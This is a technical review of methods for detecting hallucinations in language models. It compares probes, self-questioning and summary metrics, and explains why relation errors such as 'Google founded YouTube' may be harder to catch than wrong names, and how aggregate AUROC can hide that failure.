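Second, Obeso and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia, had a language model reword them and insert known errors, and ran the labelling process on the result. The process found 729 of 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unchanged text. At those rates, if one in ten entities were wrong, most of the entities labelled as hallucinated would be correct. They acknowledge that ordinary model output may be harder to check than Wikipedia text.

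Claude missed 175 inserted errors, all because it never picked out the phrases containing them. Whenever it did pick out a phrase with an inserted error, it labelled the phrase as hallucinated. The evaluation scores the probe only on the phrases Claude picked out, so errors elsewhere don't count against the probe.

The same process also produced the training labels and the long-text test labels. If Claude tends to mark obscure but true details as "Insufficient Information", a probe can improve its score by learning to flag obscure details. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4's test labels with Claude Opus 4's raised AUROC by about 0.01, but two models from the same company may share that tendency.

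Having the same names in the training and test data can also inflate a probe's score. When Tong and colleagues kept all questions about a scientist in either the training or the test data, one type of probe had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B. When they split the questions at random, so that a scientist could appear in both, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The probe had probably learned something about particular people as well as about errors. The probes that Mahaut and colleagues trained on Wikipedia triples also did much worse on a new dataset.

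#### Asking the model instead

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether asking the model would work as well as a probe. After a model had written a response, they quoted one of its sentences and asked the model whether it contained a hallucination, "Yes" or "No". They chose this format because it did better than the others they tried. They used only sentences whose labelled entities were either all supported or all hallucinated.

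AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short TriviaQA answers, but only between 0.58 and 0.68 on sentences from long responses. Llama-3.3-70B did substantially better than Llama-3.1-8B, so even larger models might do better still. Training the models for this task helped only a little. The LoRA probes did much better on long text, which suggests that the activations contain information about errors that the model doesn't use when it answers the question.

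The TriviaQA result is probably better than the method would achieve in practice. The test included only questions that the model got right in all five sampled answers or wrong in all five. This excludes questions the model got right only some of the time, which are likely to be the hardest to classify.

#### What the probe is designed to find

The training method labels entities, so it works best when an error has a clear location, such as the year in "YouTube was founded in 2009". Obeso and colleagues state that many errors are instead relational, and that in such cases "there is no single hallucinated entity to detect". They list this as a limitation and leave detecting relational errors to future work.

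In practice the boundary is less strict. Claude's instructions are to judge whether an entity is correct in its context, so it could label "Google" as unsupported in "Google founded YouTube". It also sometimes labels a whole phrase when no single name is wrong, such as a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. The senator is real, but the claim about his role may be false. These longer phrases are a minority, and half of all labelled phrases are no longer than five tokens. Obeso and colleagues don't report a separate score for relational errors, so the probe could miss most of them and still have an overall AUROC of 0.90.

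## Is a false relation between real entities harder to detect than a wrong name?

Obeso and colleagues left relational errors to future work because a probe trained to find wrong entities may have no wrong entity to find. Other self-checks could have similar trouble with a sentence like "Google founded YouTube", which names two real companies that writers often mention together, so neither name looks out of place. Experiments with sentences such as "The boy tutored the nanny" support part of this reasoning, but those sentences contain no named entities. Studies that separately score wrong names and wrong relations include named entities, but they give the detector a correct text for comparison.

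### Why a false relation might be harder

A false relation can be harder to detect because each word suits its context. In "Google founded YouTube", for example, YouTube is a company, and a company can found another company. The two names also appear together in many texts because Google owns YouTube, so a language model may learn to expect one near the other almost regardless of the verb between them. The error has no obvious location either, since changing either name or the verb can correct the claim.

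Some invented probabilities show how this could affect token likelihood. A higher NLL means a less likely claim.

| Claim | Type | First name | Verb | Second name | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google acquired YouTube | true | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 9.21 |
| Google acquired Instagram | entity error | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 12.90 |
| Google founded YouTube | relation error | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 11.51 |
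| YouTube acquired Google | role swap | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 12.21 |

In the entity error, "Google acquired Instagram", the whole difference in probability from the true claim, "Google acquired YouTube", comes from "Instagram", which is 40 times less likely than "YouTube" in the same place. In the relation error, "Google founded YouTube", "founded" is five times less likely than "acquired", and "YouTube" is half as likely as in the true claim. A detector that looks for one surprising name would therefore flag the entity error but miss the relation error. The role swap, "YouTube acquired Google", spreads the difference over all three words, and part of that difference is unrelated to the error because "YouTube" begins sentences less often than "Google".

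Having several possible repairs doesn't set relation errors apart, though, because changing any one word can also correct "Google acquired Instagram". Instagram also fits its position as well as YouTube does, since it is a company that a large technology firm bought. The main difference is that the entities in a relation error are associated by definition, whereas a tester can make an entity error from names with almost no connection, such as "Google acquired Heinz". If association causes the difficulty, an entity error that uses two closely linked names should be nearly as hard to detect as a relation error.

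Close association can also make detection easier. A model that has read about Google and YouTube thousands of times has probably read many times that Google bought YouTube. With two obscure companies, it may have learned only that their names appear in the same articles.

Some role swaps are easy to reject without knowing the specific fact. "YouTube acquired Google" looks wrong because small, young companies rarely buy much larger ones. "Compaq acquired Hewlett-Packard" is harder to reject, because both were large computer makers and the model has to know that Hewlett-Packard was the buyer in 2002. General knowledge may even support the false claim "Google founded YouTube", since large technology companies often start their own services.

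The result of a consistency check also depends on the classifier that compares the claim with new answers. Suppose the new answers all state that Google bought YouTube in 2006. An NLI model should label "YouTube acquired Google" a contradiction, but it may label "Google founded YouTube" neutral, which is the same problem that CCP has with verbs. The score might then not reveal the error, even though the new answers contain the correct relation.

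### Swapping who did what to whom

Role swaps allow a controlled test of likelihood because both versions of a sentence contain the same words. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used them to test five open models. Some swaps produced an impossible event, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and others produced one that was only unlikely, such as "The boy tutored the nanny".

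For each pair, the researchers checked whether the model gave the plausible sentence a higher score. For MPT, GPT-J and GPT-2, which read from left to right, the score was the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. BERT and RoBERTa predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so the researchers hid each part of the sentence in turn and added up the log-probabilities of the hidden parts.

They also used two other sets of sentences. One was a small set of clearer swaps, such as "The criminal is arresting the cop". The other replaced the object instead of swapping the participants, for example changing "The actor won the award" to "The actor won the battle". The table shows how often each model preferred the plausible version, where guessing would give 50%. The results for people come from their average plausibility ratings.

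| | Swap, impossible event (128 pairs) | Swap, unlikely event (129 pairs) | Clearer swap (38 pairs) | Replaced object (395 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT, 30 billion parameters | 97% | 84% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 93% | 75% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| RoBERTa large | 98% | 78% | 79% | 91% |
| BERT large | 95% | 77% | 89% | 86% |
| People | 100% | 95% | 100% | 99% |

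The models averaged 89% on replaced objects and 78% on unlikely swaps. But the unlikely swaps were also less clearly wrong to people. On a plausibility scale from 0 to 1, people rated the two versions 0.38 apart on average for unlikely swaps and 0.55 apart for replaced objects.

The 38 clearer swaps give a fairer comparison. People rated the versions in these pairs 0.76 apart, yet the models averaged only 85% on them, four percentage points below their result for replaced objects. This suggests that swaps are harder for reasons other than ambiguity, but four points on 38 pairs is a difference of only one or two pairs.

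The models got some pairs wrong that people found easy. For example, four of the five models preferred "The trainee taught the craftsman" to "The craftsman taught the trainee". Larger models did better on unlikely swaps, so current systems may make fewer such mistakes.

Choosing between two versions of a sentence is also easier than detecting an error in one sentence. Suppose a model gives one true sentence a log-probability of −30 and its false swap −32, and another true sentence −45 and its false swap −47. It ranks both pairs correctly, but the first false sentence has a higher log-probability than the second true one, so AUROC across all four sentences is only 0.75.

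Kauf and colleagues found this kind of overlap. With the models' scores scaled from 0 to 1, the average difference between the plausible and implausible versions of unlikely swaps was only 0.06. The two versions' scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and the type of swap. A sentence's score therefore depended more on its words than on who did what to whom. A detector that flagged every sentence below a fixed likelihood would perform much worse than the table suggests.

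The researchers also trained linear probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences. The probes worked better on impossible events than on unlikely ones. Probes trained only on impossible events lost accuracy on unlikely ones, so a probe trained on absurd errors may be less accurate on subtle ones.

#### The effect on a single word

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, measured how much a swap changes the likelihood of the verb. They used surprisal, which is the negative log-likelihood of one word with a base-2 logarithm:

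surprisal = −log₂ p(word, given the text before it)

The effect of a change is the surprisal of the verb in the implausible sentence minus its surprisal in the plausible one. For example, if the probability of "served" falls from 0.08 to 0.04 when the participants change places, its surprisal rises from 3.64 to 4.64 bits, so the effect is 1 bit. An effect near 0 means that the model gives the verb about the same probability in both sentences.

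The sentences came from earlier experiments on how people's brains respond to unexpected words. Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of change:

| Change | Plausible version | Implausible version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the participants | which customer the waitress served | which waitress the customer served | 120 |
| Replace one participant | which illustrator the author had hired | which readers the author had hired | 120 |
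| Change the verb form | The hearty meal was devoured | The hearty meal was devouring | 96 |

One study tested seven models: three versions of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa. Replacing a participant in a sentence raised the verb's surprisal more than swapping the participants did. The smallest GPT-2 model showed no sensitivity to swaps. These results fit the prediction that a wrong word is easier to detect than a wrong arrangement of the right words. People's first brain responses show a similar pattern, although people notice the swap soon afterwards.

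Changing the verb form had by far the largest effect in every model, which seems to count against the idea that errors in the relation are hard to detect. But this comparison involves two different words, "devoured" and "devouring", and one may be more common after "was" whatever the subject. Also, none of the three changes substitutes a different verb, as "Google founded YouTube" does.

Two further experiments investigated the cause of the weak response to swaps. In one, Lee and colleagues identified the part of the model's attention mechanism that most strongly linked the verb to its subject. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this part gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 both before and after the swap, and gave the object less than 0.20. The model therefore seems to distinguish subjects from objects, but this hardly affects the probability it assigns to the verb. However, attention weights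 are only indirect evidence of what a model uses.

In the other experiment, they trained a probe on each layer of four models to tell whether the verb suited its context. For swaps, accuracy in RoBERTa large reached about 90% before falling to about 70% in the final layers. Information about a swap can therefore be harder to read from a model's last layers, where it produces word probabilities, than from earlier ones. Testers therefore have reason to try probes on several layers when likelihood misses role swaps.

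#### From common nouns to named entities

Both studies test whether a model can judge if an event is plausible, not if a claim is true. A boy can tutor a nanny, so a model that accepts a sentence saying so hasn't necessarily made a factual error. To prefer the usual version, in which the nanny tutors the boy, the model needs only a general idea of what nannies do. It can't use a similar general rule to decide whether Compaq bought Hewlett-Packard or Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq.

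Claims about named entities could therefore be harder to judge than these sentences, or easier when the fact is famous, because the training data may state that Google acquired YouTube thousands of times in almost the same words. These two studies show that likelihood can give too little weight to who did what to whom, but they don't measure how often a model will miss a role swap between companies.

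### Judging a statement and its reversal

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested reversals of the part-whole relation, both by asking models questions and by measuring likelihood. If a wheel is part of a car, the car isn't part of the wheel, so reversing a true statement always produces a false one. The same holds for a completed takeover, but not for relations such as "is married to", which stay true when you swap the names.

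The pairs came from two sources: descriptions of everyday objects written by volunteers, and ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge. The test by questioning had three steps:

1. Ask the model whether the true statement holds, for example "Is the wheel a part of the car?"
2. If it answers correctly, reverse the pair and ask "Is the car a part of the wheel?"
3. Count the pair as known only if both answers are correct.

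The last step prevents a model from scoring well by agreeing with everything. A model that always answers "yes" gets every true statement right but every reversal wrong, so it never gets both answers in a pair right. A model that guesses at random would get both right for 25% of pairs.

GPT-4 met this standard for 69% of ConceptNet pairs when asked questions and 66% when asked to judge statements as true or false. It did better on the everyday objects. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 did much worse than GPT-4. ConceptNet contains more technical and unusual parts, so some failures probably reflect missing knowledge, not trouble with direction.

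Another test makes missing knowledge a less likely explanation. Proietti and Lenci asked GPT-4 to list the parts of 847 objects, and it listed 11,627 parts. They checked about 4,000 of these by hand and found 97.5% correct. But when they tested GPT-4 on the parts it had listed, it judged both the relation and its reversal correctly for only 81% of pairs when asked questions and 75% when given statements. GPT-4 could therefore state a relation correctly and then misjudge the same relation or its reversal.

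To test likelihood, the researchers compared the probability of a statement such as "The wheel is a part of the car" with that of its reversal. Both Llama 2 models preferred the true version about 75% of the time. The researchers suggest that likelihood works better than asking, but guessing would score 50% on the likelihood test and only 25% on the asking test, which requires two correct answers. The likelihood test also only ranks the two versions, so it doesn't show that a detector would accept one and reject the other.

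To detect that "YouTube acquired Google" is false, a model has to judge it differently from "Google acquired YouTube", which is true. This problem differs from the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues identified. Proietti and Lenci describe the curse as a failure to generalise between statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon" and "The first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong". Those statements have the same truth value, so a model should judge them the same way.

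The questions contained no reference text, so they do test self-assessment on reversed relations. But they cover only one relation, use common nouns and were tried only on models that are now old. A newer model might answer nearly all of these questions correctly and still fail on takeovers it has rarely read about.

### Detection scores by type of error

Other studies separate entity errors from relation errors directly, and *Halluverse-M3* shows the clearest difference between the two. Abdaljalil and colleagues took correct English answers to factual questions and correct English summaries of conversations, and translated them into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. A language model then inserted one error into each text by replacing a name, changing a relation or adding an unsupported statement. Two native speakers per language checked the results.

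The annotators excluded ungrammatical text, which removed many relation errors in Turkish and Hindi because changing a relation often broke the grammar in those languages. The remaining relation errors may be unrepresentative, since changes that fit easily into the sentence were more likely to be kept. The English and Arabic sets are more evenly divided among the three error types.

The researchers gave 14 models the original text and the changed version, and asked which type of error the changed version contained. The table shows the percentage each model labelled correctly in English. "Sentence" means unsupported statements.

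| Model | Entity: answers | Entity: summaries | Relation: answers | Relation: summaries | Sentence: answers | Sentence: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.5 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 52.9 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.8 | 82.2 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 63.6 | 56.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 86.9 | 83.5 | 75.1 | 70.2 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 90.1 | 86.7 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 67.6 |

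Every model did better on entity errors than on relation errors, by 9 to 14 percentage points, in every language and on both kinds of text. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also inserted the errors.

These scores don't measure self-checking, because the models could see the correct text and didn't have to decide whether the other version was false. If a model compares "Google acquired YouTube" with "Google founded YouTube", it can see that the verb changed without knowing anything about either company. It then only has to choose a label for the change.

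A tendency to choose one label could also produce the observed order. A model that answers "entity" whenever it is unsure would label most entity errors correctly and lose accuracy on the other two types, even if it noticed every change equally well. The definition of a relation error may add to the confusion because it includes changed dates and other details. If some changes could reasonably take either label, most models would disagree with the official label, which might explain why the gap is so similar for weak and strong models.

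#### A mixed result on another dataset

Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, found no such consistent order. They gave their models a passage with errors and a reference text, and asked them to mark and correct each error. The passages came from the training data for FAVA, a system that Mishra and colleagues built to find and correct errors by looking up documents. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted six types of error into these passages, which were based on Wikipedia.

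The table shows results for two types of error. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The two Phi-4 models received extra training on this task.

| Model | Entity precision | Entity recall | Entity F1 | Relation precision | Relation recall | Relation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 | 68.3 | 34.3 | 34.8 | 46.0 | 39.7 |
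| o3 | 64.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 38.9 | 46.7 | 42.4 | 31.2 | 48.0 | 37.8 |
| Phi-4 | 41.7 | 80.0 | 54.9 | 71.8 | 56.0 | 62.9 |

Measured by F1, relation errors were harder to detect than entity errors for o3 and Phi-4-mini, but easier for GPT-4.1 mini and Phi-4. But recall, the share of errors a model found, was much lower for relation errors than for entity errors in three of the four models, and about the same for both in Phi-4-mini.

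A model can notice relation errors and still have low recall on them, because it may label them as the wrong type. If it marks "founded" as wrong but calls it an entity error, the test counts a missed relation error and a false alarm for entity errors. Phi-4's results fit this pattern, with high recall but low precision on entity errors, and low recall but high precision on relation errors. Tan, Huang and Wu also suggest that the unclear boundary between the two types may explain these results.

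The test set seems to have contained only about 50 relation errors, since all the recall values for them are multiples of 2%. If so, o3 found 16, and its true recall could plausibly be from about 20% to 45%. The paper also describes o3 as another name for GPT-4o, but they are different models, so it's unclear which one produced the scores.

The same researchers also tested models on answers to questions about company finances. Five of the eight models had a higher F1 on entity errors, and the other three had a higher F1 on relation errors. But some of the relation errors in this test make a sentence contradict itself. In one example, earnings "decreased" from $32.8 million to $35.1 million. A model can catch that by comparing the two numbers, whereas nothing in "Google founded YouTube" shows that it is false.

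Mishra and colleagues tested ChatGPT without external documents, which is closer to a self-check. They report that FAVA did 23.7% better than ChatGPT, with or without documents, at identifying types of error. That score averages six types, so it can't show whether ChatGPT had more trouble with relations than with names. It also weights each type equally, although relation errors made up only 2.8% of the errors annotators found in answers from Llama 2 70B.

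These per-type results therefore don't establish that false relations are harder than wrong names for models to detect from stored knowledge. The part-whole test comes closer because it provides no reference text, but it has no matching set of entity errors. A direct comparison would test the same model on "Google acquired Instagram", "Google founded YouTube" and "YouTube acquired Google" without reference text, and report results separately for each type of error.

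### Why one relation may cause more errors than another

A separate score for relation errors would still combine relations that may behave very differently. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied which relations lead models to invent answers. They suggest that the cause may partly be how a model represents each relation internally.

A model represents a name such as "Eiffel Tower" as a long list of numbers. For some relations, one simple rule converts the numbers for the subject into something close to the numbers for the object. If s is the subject's list and o is the object's, the rule is

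predicted o = W × s + b

The table of weights W and the list b are the same for every subject of the relation. For "is in the country", they should convert the Eiffel Tower into something near France and the Colosseum into something near Italy. Lu and colleagues call a relation linear to the extent that such a rule works.

One hypothesis is that a linear relation makes it easy for a model to produce an answer for any subject, including one that it has never encountered. For example, a linear rule that maps landmarks to countries still gives a country for an invented landmark. For a less linear relation, such as who someone's father is, the model has to rely more on specific facts. Without those facts, it may have more difficulty producing an answer and be more likely to respond "I don't know."

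To measure linearity, they fitted the rule for each relation on 75% of the known triples and tested it on the rest. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The linearity score is the average improvement that the rule gives:

linearity = average of (similarity of predicted o and o − similarity of s and o)

For instance, if the subject's numbers have a similarity of 0.05 to the object's numbers, and the prediction has a similarity of 0.95 to them, the improvement is 0.90. In the paper's examples, linearity is 0.94 for the relation between a landmark and its country, and 0.62 for the relation between a company and its chief executive.

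They then invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models about them. The models were versions of Gemma, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Since the subjects were made up, any specific answer counted as a hallucination, and the right response was to admit not knowing. For example, one model placed the invented "Tedoso Hall" in the United States. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real matches for only 5 of the 3,000 prompts.

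Models invented answers more often for more linear relations. The correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. It was also 0.58 for a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. But each correlation was calculated from only 15 relations, so a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

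Linearity may also not be the cause. A model that knows nothing about a landmark can still guess its continent from a short list, but it has no such list for a person's father. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still predicted hallucination after they adjusted for simple measures of this kind, but acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They didn't change the models' internal representations to see whether the answers changed, which would be a more direct test.

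When the researchers also asked about real subjects, wrong answers for linear relations were more often of the right kind, such as a real company when the question asked who made a product. A detector that looks for out-of-place words would have trouble with these mistakes. But when models answered, they were also more accurate on linear relations. The same relation could therefore produce few errors about famous subjects and many plausible ones about obscure subjects.

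These results don't measure how well a model detects a false relation, because the questions always stated the relation correctly and asked the model for the object. The 15 relations also didn't include "founded" or "acquired". The results are still a reason to report scores for each relation separately. A model might judge claims about which country a landmark is in quite differently from claims about who founded a company, and an average over both could change just because the mix of claims changed.

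## Why can a good overall score hide failure on one type of error?

Most test sets mix several types of error, and most papers report a single AUROC for all of them. A detector can therefore do well overall while failing on a rare type. Suppose that 90% of the false claims in a test are entity errors and 10% are relation errors. A detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on the entity errors and 0.55 on the relation errors, both measured against the same true claims. Its overall AUROC is

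0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.865

That looks like a good detector, but on claims such as "Google founded YouTube" it is close to guessing.

The calculation works because AUROC compares a random false claim with a random true one, and in this test the false claim is an entity error nine times out of ten. For any number of types,

overall AUROC = Σ (share of false claims that are of type k) × (AUROC for type k)

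The detector's performance on relation errors barely affects the overall AUROC, which would be 0.91 if the detector were perfect on them and 0.86 if it guessed. Mishra and colleagues found that relation errors made up 4.7% of all errors in ChatGPT's answers. At that share, the difference would be only about 0.02.

The mix of errors can also change which detector scores higher. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on both types scores lower than the first one in this test, 0.80 to 0.865. It would score higher in a test with equal numbers of each type, because the first detector's overall AUROC would fall to 0.725.

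The formula doesn't hold if each group of false claims has its own true claims. The overall score can then be higher than the score for every group. Suppose a detector gives every claim about local news an error score of 0.8 and every claim about famous companies 0.2. Its AUROC within each topic is 0.5. But if 90 of 100 local-news claims are false and only 10 of 100 company claims are, its overall AUROC is 0.90, because most of the false claims come from the topic with the higher error score.

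*HALP* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model that answers questions about images will hallucinate, before the model has written anything. The probe's AUROC averages 0.76 across eight fields of application. It reaches 0.86 in one field, where 7% of the answers were hallucinated, but only 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, in the field with the most hallucinations (47%). An average across types of error can hide a failure in the same way as this average across fields.

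Some evidence suggests that error type matters less when you are only choosing between detectors. Agnimo and colleagues found that uncertainty scores ranked in much the same order on two types of hallucination, though the best one could differ. But a detector's accuracy can vary between error types even if its rank doesn't. For example, it could rank first on both entity and relation errors with an AUROC of 0.90 on one and 0.55 on the other.

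### What researchers found when testing summaries

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries met this problem before most work on self-checking. They use programs called metrics to score how well a summary agrees with the article it summarises. One well-known metric is BARTScore, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses BART, a language model that reads one text and writes another, and rests on the idea that a good summary should be easy to generate from its source. If p₁, p₂, … pₘ are the probabilities BART gives to the summary's tokens, each given the source document and the summary so far, then

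BARTScore = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ) / m

This is the average log-likelihood per token, as in a self-check based on token likelihood, except that the model can see the source. Suppose an article reports that Google acquired YouTube and mentions Yahoo as a rival bidder. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Summary | First name | Verb | Second name | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
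| Google acquired YouTube | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.61 |
| Yahoo acquired YouTube | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −1.15 |
| Google founded YouTube | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −1.61 |

Both false summaries score lower than the true one, but the score drops less for the wrong name than for the wrong verb, because Yahoo also appears in the article.

#### FRANK

FRANK, the benchmark by Pagnoni and colleagues, made it possible to check which errors such metrics catch. It divides errors into seven types in three families:

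| Family | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Semantic frame | wrong relation; wrong entity; wrong circumstance, such as a date or place |
| Discourse | a pronoun that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing; a wrong link between statements, such as a false cause |
| Content verifiability | information that isn't in the article; grammar too broken to understand |

Annotators used these types to label errors in 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles from two collections, CNN/DM and XSum. The researchers then measured how well each metric's scores correlated with the human judgements.

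The researchers first had to deal with a problem similar to the one with local news and company claims. Across all the summaries, a metric called FEQA seemed to follow human judgement, but among summaries by any one system the relationship almost disappeared, because FEQA mostly reflected differences between the systems and collections. The researchers therefore used partial correlation, which removes those differences, and FEQA's correlation with human judgement was then 0.00.

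To measure how much each family of errors contributed to the correlation, they recalculated it without that family's errors. A large drop means the metric's agreement with people depended on catching those errors.

BERTScore, which compares the tokens of the summary with those of the article by meaning, had the highest partial correlation, at 0.27. Most of that correlation came from content verifiability errors, and its correlation with semantic frame errors was low. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially altered sentences, had a lower overall correlation of 0.20 but was the best metric on semantic frame errors. A tester who chose by overall correlation would pick the weaker metric for semantic frame errors such as "Google founded YouTube". When the researchers correlated ranks instead of raw scores, FactCC also came first overall, with 0.30 to BERTScore's 0.24.

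The mix of errors may also explain why FactCC's correlation was 0.36 on CNN/DM but only 0.07 on XSum. XSum summaries contain an unusually large amount of information that isn't in the article, and FactCC may not be good at detecting this kind of error.

FRANK's results by family don't give a separate figure for relation errors, since the semantic frame family also includes wrong entities, dates and places. When a type is left out, the change in score also depends on both how common the type is and how well the metric detects it. In the example that began this section, leaving out the relation errors would raise the AUROC from 0.865 to 0.90. If relation errors made up only 1% of the false claims, leaving them out would raise it by less than 0.004, even though the detector would be just as bad at finding them. A small change can therefore mean either that the metric detects the type about as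 well as the others or that the type is rare.

#### Mixed results for BARTScore

Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022) applied FRANK's seven error types to 408 summaries of scientific papers and government reports in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* After they trained BART further on the same kinds of document, BARTScore had the best overall correlation with human judgements of factual consistency, at 0.51 for the reports and 0.32 for the papers, where it tied with another metric, SummaC.

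But when they left out one type of error at a time, they found that BARTScore identified entity errors poorly. They suggest that BART treats a wrong but closely related entity from the source document as plausible, as with "Yahoo" in the example. BARTScore was better at finding wrong links between sentences. SummaC, which checks whether the document entails each sentence of the summary, was good at finding entity errors. Averaging the two metrics raised the correlation to 0.38 for the papers and 0.59 for the reports, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

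Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, tested BARTScore on FRANK. They relabeled a family of errors as correct, rather than leaving it out, and measured the effect. BARTScore did well on semantic frame errors in CNN/DM. It also did well on discourse errors in XSum, which is odd because Pagnoni and colleagues report that XSum's one-sentence summaries contain no discourse errors.

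The CNN/DM result doesn't necessarily contradict Koh and colleagues' result. BARTScore could do well on semantic frame errors overall by catching wrong relations and dates while missing wrong names. The two studies also used different kinds of documents.

All of these metrics compare a summary with a source document, so BARTScore's weakness with names is little evidence of how a self-check would handle them. But the same method works for a self-check, because a tester can break down any detector's score by type of error.

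### One detector, many possible scores

Even a score for a single type of error depends on how the benchmark defines and counts errors. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection, argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together. They write the score of detector d on benchmark B as an average:

S(d; B) = average over B of μ(converted output of d, correct label)

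Here μ is the benchmark's metric. The conversion turns the detector's output into the form the benchmark requires, for example by applying a threshold or by combining the verdicts on several claims into one verdict on the whole answer. Changing the conversion can change the score even when the detector stays the same.

Belikova and Rykov compare benchmarks on three properties:

- Provenance is how the errors came about. A model may make them in ordinary use, or researchers may provoke them, for example by withholding a document that the model needs. Researchers can also write or insert the errors themselves, which lets them control the types but may leave artificial patterns for a detector to learn.
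- Typology is the set of labels. A benchmark that labels answers only as "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated" can't show whether a detector finds wrong names but misses wrong relations.
- Granularity is the unit that the benchmark scores, such as a whole answer, a claim or a span (a marked stretch of text).

In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, entity or sentence and on which metric it uses for that unit.

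Suppose a detector checks the relation error "Google founded YouTube" and marks only "founded", but the annotator marked all three words. If the benchmark scores whole sentences, the detector gets 1.00 for finding the bad sentence. If it counts words, precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.50. If it divides the number of characters both marked by the number either marked, the score is 7/22, or 0.32. If it requires exactly the same span, the score is 0. Annotators are less likely to disagree about where the error is in "Google acquired Instagram", because they can mark just the wrong name. A detector could therefore score lower on relation errors partly because people mark them less consistently.

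Belikova and Rykov measured how often people disagree in this way, using 154 English texts that several annotators had marked. In 22% of the pairs where two people had marked different text, one person's marks lay inside the other's and had the same number of separate spans. They then treated one person's marks as a detector's prediction and scored them against everyone else's combined marks. The second column below covers 376 cases in which that person's marks lay inside the combined ones. The third column gives the scores for a fake detector that marks one character of each error.

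| Metric | Marks inside the combined marks | One character per error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared characters, as a share of all marked characters | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Character F1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Belikova and Rykov propose the last metric, which gives full credit to any mark inside the annotated span. It doesn't penalise a detector for marking "founded" instead of the whole sentence, but it also gives the fake detector a perfect score. They therefore recommend reporting it with a metric that measures how much of the error the detector marked.

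### What detectors rely on in a chain of reasoning

A detector can also score well by using information its designers didn't intend it to use. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reasoning problems, where a model writes out several steps before giving its final answer. Some detectors are meant to assess those steps, but they might just be comparing the final answers.

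The researchers changed the responses in two ways, keeping the original label of correct or incorrect each time:

- FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, in the same wording, and leaves the reasoning as it was.
- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the final answer.

A detector that assesses the reasoning should still be able to separate responses that were originally right from those that were originally wrong. The researchers tested seven existing detectors and one of their own, TRACT, on five models and four sets of problems, with ten sampled responses to each problem. These are some of the AUROC values:

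| Detector | Problems and model | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | all | 0.50 | 0.35–0.61 |
| Semantic entropy (normalised) | mathematics, Nemotron-30B | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| RACE | tracking swapped objects, Gemma-3-27B | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| RACE | graduate-level science, Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| TRACT | tracking swapped objects, Gemma-3-27B | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Exact-match repetition and semantic entropy score 0.50 under FORCE in every case, because both methods compare only the sampled answers and FORCE makes those answers identical. Comparing only answers isn't a fault if the user just wants to know whether the final answer is right, but it means that a high score on unchanged responses is no evidence that these methods can find a mistake in the reasoning. The high value for semantic entropy under REMOVE may come from derivations that still contain the result after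 the announcement is gone.

RACE's result is more surprising, because it was built to judge the consistency of the reasoning as well as the answer. On the science problems under FORCE, it tends to rate originally correct responses as more suspicious than incorrect ones. When the researchers revealed the responses one step at a time, the scores from RACE and exact-match repetition changed most when the final answer appeared.

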